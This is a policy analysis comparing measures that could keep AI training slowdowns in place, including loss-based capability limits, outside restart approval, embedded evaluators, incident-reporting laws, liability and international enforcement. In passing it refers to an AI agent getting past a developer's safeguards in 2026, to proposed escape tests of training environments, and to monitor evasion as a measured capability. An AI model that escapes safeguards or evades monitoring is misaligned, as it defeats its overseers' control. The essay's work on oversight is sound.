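### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or explain what would happen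 to a developer that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower is better for both.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss trend, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's models:

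| Model | Loss after pretraining | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or test a model. A limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous and is the stage both companies halted after the incidents of summer 2026. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not figures. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including how well a model evades monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combined measure would be harder to manipulate, but also harder to turn into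 a single limit that everyone interprets the same way.

### Outside approval before a restart

An outside judge might have found the gap in OpenAI's safeguards before an agent got past them in September 2026. A developer could name the judge and the test for resuming training before any incident happens. For example, independent testers might get two weeks to try to help an agent escape from the training environment, and training would resume only if they failed.

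If an outside body decided when a halt could end, a company couldn't end one merely because it had lost patience. This might not make every halt longer, since the FAA approved the return of the Boeing 737 MAX 9 after 18 days. But an outside body has a reason to delay, because people will blame it for an accident after an early restart and seldom for a restart a month late.

A company that hires an outside judge under contract can cancel the contract or choose a more lenient judge next time. It can't do either if the law requires a regulator's approval, although a new government could still appoint a more lenient regulator.

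### Evaluators inside companies

Anthropic already publishes risk reports that run to hundreds of pages. In September, Amodei conceded their main weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how the company divides its computing power. Tracking computing power would be especially useful during a slowdown. In August, for example, an evaluator could have reported that OpenAI was moving computing power from Astra to other models.

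Anthropic can still control what evaluators publish, as it did when it redacted parts of METR's October assessment. But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. With the same right, an evaluator could also tell the public if the company withdrew the evaluator's access.

Outside evaluators make it much harder for an AI company to drop a safeguard quietly, but they can't prevent it from doing so openly. A new owner or a round of cost cutting could also end their access.

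### Agreements among developers

OpenAI argues that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. If every leading developer waits 60 days, none loses ground to the others. But each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and any of them could leave. If one did, the others would probably follow, so an agreement might collapse faster than separate company rules would.

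Agreements to slow down also carry a legal risk, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Concern for safety is not an automatic defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because bidding would lead to dangerous work.

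Courts are usually more lenient towards joint technical standards, so developers would face less legal risk if they agreed on how to test a training environment than if they agreed to stop training for three months. The idea Kaplan was answering, that each developer would adopt the common limits individually, may reduce the risk, though courts can infer an agreement from companies' behaviour. The risk largely disappears if a law sets the limit.

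Amodei describes another way to spread caution, without any agreement. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in. This pressure also depends on recruits continuing to care about such practices.

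### Incident reports in Europe and California

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to impose fines from August 2026. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert an authority.

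| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Maximum fine | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Maximum fine for a developer with $68 billion in yearly revenue | About $2 billion | $1 million |

The $68 billion is Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

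The European law covers more models because its threshold is ten times lower. But its definition of a serious incident centres on harm such as deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so an intrusion that the victim repairs within weeks may not qualify. It is also less clear how far the duty covers a model that is still in training and unreleased in Europe.

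Better incident reporting would help keep attention on a company after news coverage stops. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for common reporting protocols across countries. But reporting requirements do little to reduce commercial pressure, because a company can report an incident and resume training the next day.

### Liability, insurance and pay

Victims can sue a developer even if regulators lose interest. An earlier incident also makes it harder for the developer to claim it could not have foreseen the next one, which gives it a reason to keep the safeguards it added. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law.

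However, damages depend on how much harm was done, and a moderate incident does limited harm by definition. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but thinks it can't ensure safety on its own, and Amodei agrees that regulation is also needed.

An insurer can act before anyone gets hurt by charging a careless developer more or refusing to cover it. This works for nuclear operators, which jointly own their insurer. It would work less well for an AI company rich enough to pay its own losses. An extra premium of $10 million a year would be less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue.

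Linking executives' pay to safety, as Microsoft did in 2024, gives them a personal reason to maintain safeguards. But for an executive who owns $100 million in company shares, a 2% rise in the share price would make up for losing a $2 million safety bonus. Bonuses that depend on the number of reported incidents can also encourage executives to hide incidents. Companies would do better to base bonuses on the results of outside tests and hold back part of the money for several years.

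### Comparing the options

| Measure | Who can end it | Cost of ending it | Who would notice | Cause of reversal it removes | Cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal wait before using a new model | Congress | A public vote | Evaluators, if they have access | Pressure from US rivals | Elections; foreign rivals |
| Restart approval required by law | Congress or a lenient regulator | A public decision | Rivals, victims and the press | The company's impatience | Elections |
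| Evaluators inside companies | The company | Bad publicity | The evaluators | Quiet lapses | New owners; cost cutting |
| Agreement among developers | Any member | Others may leave too | Other members, if they can check | Pressure from other members | Cheating; developers outside it |
| Duty to report incidents | Lawmakers | A public vote | Regulators | Some of the fading attention | Rivals; cost cutting |
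| Liability | Lawmakers and courts | A public decision | Victims and their lawyers | Dependence on one agency | Rivals; harm too small for a lawsuit |
| Insurance conditions | The insurer, or a company that insures itself | Higher premiums or lost cover | The insurer | Some cost cutting | Rivals |
| Pay tied to safety | The board | Little | Shareholders, if the terms are public | Some managers' cost cutting | New owners; rivals |

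The most promising combination is a legal requirement and evaluators inside the company. The law would prevent the company from ending the measure on its own, and the evaluators would notice if it stopped complying. A law alone could fail. Facebook allegedly broke its first privacy order within months, and the penalty came years later.

### What governments are willing to enforce

The US government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

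Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding. Until the accord is binding, a company that stops complying risks mainly embarrassment and the government's displeasure. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions, so Congress may become more willing to act.

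A federal law could also make caution easier to undo if it replaced state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must override state rules because differing rules are costly and confusing. Amodei wants a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A single set of rules would be simpler to follow, but one change in Congress could then weaken them everywhere.

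There is even less to enforce internationally. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each government learn about an incident sooner, but it wouldn't by itself let either one inspect the other's developers or stop them from training models.

### The case against a longer slowdown

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One suspicion is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative commentary, asks who would benefit most from the rules. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $68 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $100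 million.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from some requirements, as SB 53 does with its strictest duties. The proposed wait would also mainly affect leading developers, because it applies to new frontier models. But capture is a particular danger for anyone who judges rules by how long they last. Established companies have an incentive to preserve a rule that keeps competitors out, so such a rule could last for decades without making AI safer.

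Another objection is that China would catch up. Amodei puts the US lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If only US developers had to wait, a delay of 126 days would use up between about a third and two-thirds of that lead. Sebastian Raschka estimates the lead at three months, and the delay would use up all of that. Amodei's answer is to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose. A long US slowdown would therefore depend partly on export controls, which a later government could relax.

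Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing its help with finding treatments for diseases. A treatment that arrives four months late can't help people who die in the meantime. The proposed wait limits this harm because it applies only to AI research, so doctors and scientists could use a finished model right away. A full training halt would delay the next model for everyone, so it would be harder to justify once the developer has fixed the fault behind the incident.
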